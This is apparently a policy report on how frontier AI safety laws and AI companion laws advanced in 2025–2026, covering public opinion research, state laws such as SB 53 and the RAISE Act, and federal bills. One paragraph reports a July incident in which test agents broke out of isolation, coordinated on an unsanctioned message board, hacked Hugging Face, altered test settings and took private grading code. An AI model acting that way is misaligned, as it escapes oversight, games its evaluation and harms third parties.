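On many issues, voters adopt their party's position once they know it. Information about which party or politician supports a policy is called a partisan cue. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found broad support from both parties in the early years of AI policy, when no such cues were established. Experiments that describe an audit rule without mentioning a party may therefore overestimate the support it would keep after a president attacked it. Partisan cues could also limit spillover, since Republicans and Democrats might stay united on children's chatbots but divide over frontier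 AI.

### When extreme activists help moderate ones

Concern can also spread between groups within a movement. The radical flank effect is the change that extreme activists cause in public support for moderate ones. It is positive if the extreme activists make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they make the whole movement look dangerous.

In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of another group in the same movement. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when only its agenda was radical. Participants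 saw the moderates as less extreme by contrast, identified with them more and so supported them more.

The radicals themselves do not usually benefit. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movements that used them.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). In November 2022, supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. The pollster YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for the moderate group rose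 from about 50% to 53%.

The increase was small, and the study had no comparison group that missed the news. A United Nations climate conference was also under way that week, so some people may have heard about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth simply because they were following climate news.

Violence appears riskier for a movement when researchers measure votes. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black protests in the 1960s, used rainfall to separate the effect of violent protests from other causes. Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide the presidential election. Nonviolent protests had helped the Democrats.

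### The attacks of April 2026

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a man from Texas, and prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that investigators were still trying in June to identify a young woman who had phoned the man's hotel to request a late checkout. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, so fear of AI may be only part of the explanation. He had not been tried at that point.

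The same month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers". The note indicates a grievance about local development, but nothing in it connects the shooting to any organization or to fears about frontier models.

The Just Stop Oil study does not show that these attacks helped moderate AI safety groups. Just Stop Oil blocked a road, while the attackers endangered people in their homes. The contrast effect also requires the public to recognize two separate groups, and most people could not name a moderate organization that campaigns on frontier AI. People who had never heard of one could easily judge the whole movement by the attacks. Companies could then use the Altman case to argue that warnings of extinction are themselves dangerous.

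There is no good estimate of how the attacks changed opinion. Voters still sided against data centers in nearly every local contest that November, so the Indianapolis shooting evidently did not discredit opposition to data centers with most of them. Support for frontier safety measures is based less on direct experience than anger over data centers is, and further violence could damage it more.

### What survives after the survey ends

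Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a message changed people's answers. It is much harder to establish whether those people will later vote or protest differently, as a large experiment on AI and jobs illustrates.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictional politician, or read nothing. In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

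However, the pessimistic statement did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition, and the other two lowered willingness by about three points. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did so on the website. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

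Survey experiments that show participants one paragraph may underestimate the effect of a real scandal, which can stay in the news for weeks, bring organizers new recruits and lead to a lawsuit that produces more news. They may also overestimate it, because participants have to read the message, while most people outside a survey would ignore it or hear the company's reply.

Battiston and colleagues also found weak evidence that every statement, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies. Just thinking about AI may make people favor more rules. If researchers compared a story about a chatbot death with no story at all, they could mistake this general effect for spillover from one harm to another.

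### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of four news stories of similar length:

- a neutral story about AI, such as a company opening an office
- a story about a teenager's death after long use of a chatbot
- the same story, with the news that the state has since passed a law on children and chatbots
- a story about a frontier model breaking into another company's computers

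All participants would then say separately whether they supported each frontier safety measure, from incident reporting to a pause, because concern about one harm might raise support for only the mild measures. The questions should describe each measure's drawbacks and leave out the word "children".

| Comparison | Spillover | Crowding out | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death story against neutral story | Support for frontier measures rises | Support falls | No change |
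| Death and new law against death alone | Support stays up | Support falls | No change |

The second comparison would test both Leicht's argument and the thermostatic prediction that one well-publicized AI law lowers demand for others. Researchers could use the break-in story to measure how much a frontier incident shifts people's views, and then judge whether any spillover from the chatbot story was large enough to matter.

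People can say they support several causes without giving anything up, so participants should also have to choose between causes. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered for August to November 2026, has people divide $100 among four organizations. Researchers could have participants divide money between a child-safety group and a frontier safety group to detect crowding out among people who say they favor both. They could then invite participants to write to their representative and count how many do.

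If 60% of the neutral group supported audits, the researchers would need about 4,100 people in each group, or more than 16,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. They should also survey everyone again after two or three months. If only a quarter responded, as in Battiston and colleagues' study, the follow-up could reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more.

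Even this experiment would not detect crowding out among legislators, who have to choose which bills get a hearing. Researchers could look for it by checking in legislative records whether the sponsors of companion laws later sponsored frontier bills more often than similar colleagues did.

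## The record of lawmaking on frontier AI safety

The backlash against AI companions can't have started frontier lawmaking, because California's legislature passed a frontier safety bill in August 2024, two months before Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI. It could still have helped later bills or made them stricter. By early December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had binding laws for frontier developers. Congress had enacted none, but within a few months its members had moved from proposing audits and incident reports to proposing that the government be able to block dangerous models.

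### The states adopt mild rules

California's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued to enforce these duties.

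OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for an alternative.

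Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the group's advice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they know the most about their models, but makes them disclose those practices so that government bodies can check what they say. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

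SB 53 omitted the yearly audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Anthropic endorsed the bill, so the legislature had gained a major developer's full support by dropping the provisions that could have stopped a product.

New York also enacted a weaker law than its legislators first passed. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a repeated violation from $30 million to $3 million. A new state office will oversee developers, who will have to report incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027.

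Illinois has since enacted a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends the three states' approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Ziosi also favors collecting evidence before writing stricter requirements, but says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that officials get enough information about serious incidents. Both positions are responses to Collingridge's problem of timing. Incident reports give legislators better evidence, but they don't stop a dangerous release in the meantime.

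### Europe's rules came before a companion backlash

The EU acted earlier than the American states and went further. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

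These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, which in many cases includes using outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

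In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on risky uses such as hiring, but left the duties for the most capable models in place. European negotiators had settled those duties in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and few people were talking about AI companions. Frontier rules can evidently pass without a backlash against companions, at least in a political system that was already writing a broad AI law.

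### The executive order and its exemption

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had led the opposition to the moratorium after deciding that it could let companies exploit children. Congress had not yet voted on a frontier safety law, but the Senate's vote preserved the states' power to pass one. California enacted one three months later.

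President Trump returned to the issue with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to make some broadband funding depend on a state's compliance. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but not otherwise lawful protections for children.

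The exemption limits only what the advisers may propose to Congress, and does not formally prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law. But states could still infer from it which laws the administration was least likely to fight, and it did not cover frontier safety. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, so the order did not stop every state that wanted to regulate developers.

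### From a draft about reporting to talks about blocking models

The first serious federal proposal of 2026 would have copied the states' rules and overridden their laws. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives its main terms. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds closely follow SB 53, which suggests the drafters reused its text, as Kingdon would expect. The maximum penalty, $1 million a day, was much higher than SB 53's.

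The draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use. According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Most AI companion laws concern how a product behaves with its users, so they would probably have survived. The draft thus treated frontier laws and companion laws differently, much as the president's order did.

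Safety groups attacked the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called it a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes further opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labor groups, but calls it the best chance yet of significant federal action.

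On July 23, Obernolte and cosponsors including Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards so that rules don't vary by state. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give companies clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI.

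Frontier AI's first major trigger event also came that month. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could hack. The independent evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code. The company called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

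Nobody died, but the break-in had high signal value, because it suggested that a leading developer did not fully control its own systems.

By September, three senators were discussing a bill that would go further than audits. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Nobody had published a text, and the sources were aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks, so the proposal's exact strength is uncertain.

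The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also publicly raised concerns about the bill. The president's continued opposition to regulation was another obstacle, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone.

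The House had stalled as well. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September, including one that would have required audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI. The House did pass two bills that dealt with complaints constituents already had. One, passed that week, covers who pays for the electricity that data centers use. The other, passed in June, is the children's online safety bill that covers chatbots.

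Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so the committee could not take up a bill until after the election. Opponents also blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board.

### A voluntary accord

While the Senate was stuck, the White House got promises from the companies. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September. The commitment called for independent audits and strong internal controls, but the country continued to rely on self-regulation.

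The companies later agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, when each company should also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

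Outside audits are a stronger check than anything in SB 53. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing them, and the companies have made no enforceable promise. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, give it a narrow assignment and still meet the deadline for hiring one. The accord will be worth more if the auditors publish findings that a company would have preferred to keep private.

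### Stronger bills after the election

On November 19, two weeks after the midterms, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by a full discussion draft around the beginning of December. Meanwhile, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, and Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three for the AI newsletter Transformer. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Beyond that they differ:

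- The revised **FRONTIER Act** relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The **MONITOR Act** also uses independent organizations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would have to meet government standards and would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against others.

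SAFE also comes closest to controlling the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of SAFE's provisions would start only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

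A more radical bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, had appeared in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason magazine objected that this would make some existing AI illegal. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This narrower ban is much closer to what SAFE would let a regulator do.

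### Which rungs have become law

| Rung | In law | Voluntary or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | California, Illinois, the EU, and New York from January 2027 | FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts |
| Testing before release | The EU | Voluntary federal reviews; FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts |
| Outside audits | Not in SB 53 or the RAISE Act; the EU's code asks for outside evaluators in many cases | The September accord; FRONTIER Act; SB 1047, vetoed |
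| Power to block a release | The EU can restrict or recall a model | The Senate talks; revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts; SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, through the courts |
| Pause | Nowhere | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; the SAFE AI Act could slow development |

The federal reviews in the table come from an executive order that Trump signed in early June. U.S. legislators have enacted the lowest rung and often proposed the higher ones. This fits Olson's prediction that developers would block or weaken costly rules.

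### What changed minds in Congress

The federal bills changed in three ways during 2026, at different times, so a single cause is unlikely to explain them all.

State law is a better explanation for the reporting and audit provisions in the June draft than the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened later and so cannot have prompted them. Congress had SB 53 to copy, and a growing number of state laws gave companies a reason to want a national standard.

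By September, after the break-in and before the election, the Senate talks included the power to block a model. Jacobs later gave the incident as a reason to act, saying companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings. Most people in the Engagious focus groups had never heard of the break-in, so legislators seem to have been reacting to something most voters didn't know about. That is evidence against the idea that public anger drove them.

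National security helps explain why Republicans took part. The federal reviews that Trump ordered in June dealt with cybersecurity. Cruz said the Senate talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The director of national intelligence chairs the White House task force that set the accord's deadlines. Ziosi notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, which would worry a security agency even if no AI agent had ever escaped a test. But opponents of regulation also appeal to national security, warning that strict rules would help China.

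The treatment of state laws changed last. Overriding them was a goal of the June draft, the July bill and the September talks, but the three bills of November and December would let stronger state laws stand. Democrats had just won control of both chambers, starting in January, so they had less need to offer preemption in exchange for Republican votes. Obernolte is no longer a formal cosponsor of Trahan's revised bill, though the two are still talking. The election can't fully explain the change, because Maloy, a Utah Republican, praised SAFE for leaving room for states to set their own safeguards.

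Company support explains the limits of these measures better than it explains the demand for them. In the autumn, Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill, which leaked on October 16. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to keep people in control of AI, but their call was so general that it commits the company to very little.

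The evidence for a consumer backlash is weaker. Neither Obernolte nor SAFE's sponsors mentioned AI companions or children when announcing their bills. Jacobs did say Americans were "rightly concerned about unchecked AI", but she was talking about public safety, infrastructure and national security. A later essay by Trahan gives the backlash theory more support. According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, she argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters want. In the same series, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative, argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

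Politicians' stated reasons are weak evidence, because someone trying to win over colleagues will talk about hackers rather than opinion polls. General hostility to AI may have made all these bills safer to sponsor. But AI was rarely the main campaign issue, as Smith (2026) points out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, and anger about data centers was more prominent than anger about companions. The break-in and national security probably explain most of the move toward blocking models, and the election probably explains most of the retreat from preemption. Opposition to companions probably had a small effect on both.

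The new majority could still fail to pass anything. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation, and therefore expects room only for a modest law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strict frontier bill would need many Republican votes besides Maloy's. However, Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as a formal version of what the administration already does, and Trump might find it harder to object to a bill he could present as his own policy.

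### Why companion laws moved faster

Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, while only three have ever passed a frontier safety law. California tightened its rules on companion chatbots with a second law, but its second frontier safety bill, SB 53, was milder than the one Governor Newsom had vetoed. As a result, the state now requires independent audits of certain chatbots for children but not of frontier models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

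The most obvious difference between consumer AI harms and frontier risks is who the victims are. Bereaved parents can testify, but the main victim of the July break-in was a technology company, Hugging Face, and few voters will press their senators to act on its behalf. A parent's lawsuit also lets lawyers obtain chat logs and keep a case in the news for a year, whereas developers and evaluators hold most of the evidence about frontier risks.

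Developers lobbied in fairly similar ways on consumer AI and frontier safety bills, opposing strict ones and accepting milder ones. But a power to block releases threatens every frontier developer's main product, and a company cannot comply with a refusal in advance, as it can with a rule on age checks.

Frontier safety rules also require expertise that governments mostly lack. An investigator can check whether a chatbot flirts with minors by opening an account as a 13-year-old, but testing whether a model can help with a weapon takes specialists, secure facilities and the company's cooperation. This is partly why the senators argued so much about who would do the testing.

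Depending on company experts may influence what legislators consider possible. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation appear infeasible or even anti-American. After hearing mostly from industry, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, still favored strong rules. In September 2025 they introduced a bill to bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing program.

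### Children first, or children instead?

A month after introducing their frontier AI bill, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would keep minors off AI companions. Because the frontier bill came first, their work on companions did not lead them to it. Casar had also joined the political campaign that grew out of the ChatGPT boycott. In such cases, distrust of AI companies may explain support for both frontier and consumer AI causes better than spillover from one to the other.

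Concern for children has most clearly helped frontier AI rules by protecting the states' power to legislate, as when Blackburn turned against the 2025 moratorium. In June, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, made a similar argument against the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which he opposed partly because states had done more for children than the draft would. Child-safety groups and frontier safety groups have a reason to fight a preemption bill together as long as it threatens both state child-safety laws and state frontier AI laws.

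This alliance depends on how the bill is written. Under the terms of either the president's order or the June draft, a group that cares only about children could drop its opposition without losing much. Frontier safety groups would then have to oppose the bill without their most sympathetic ally.

There is also direct evidence that the two causes compete for legislators' time, which is separate from whether they compete for voters' attention. Cruz had scheduled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The cancellation probably delayed the frontier bill by only a few weeks, since the senators still could not agree on the text in September, but those were the last weeks before the campaign took priority.

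California offers a better model for people who want laws on both frontier safety and companion chatbots. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier safety law, and the state's first companion chatbot law within two weeks of each other, and there is no sign that legislators gave up one to get the other. The independent auditors who check children's chatbots could later examine frontier models, but legislators would first have to pass the audit requirement they left out of SB 53, either by persuading developers to accept it or by overcoming their opposition.
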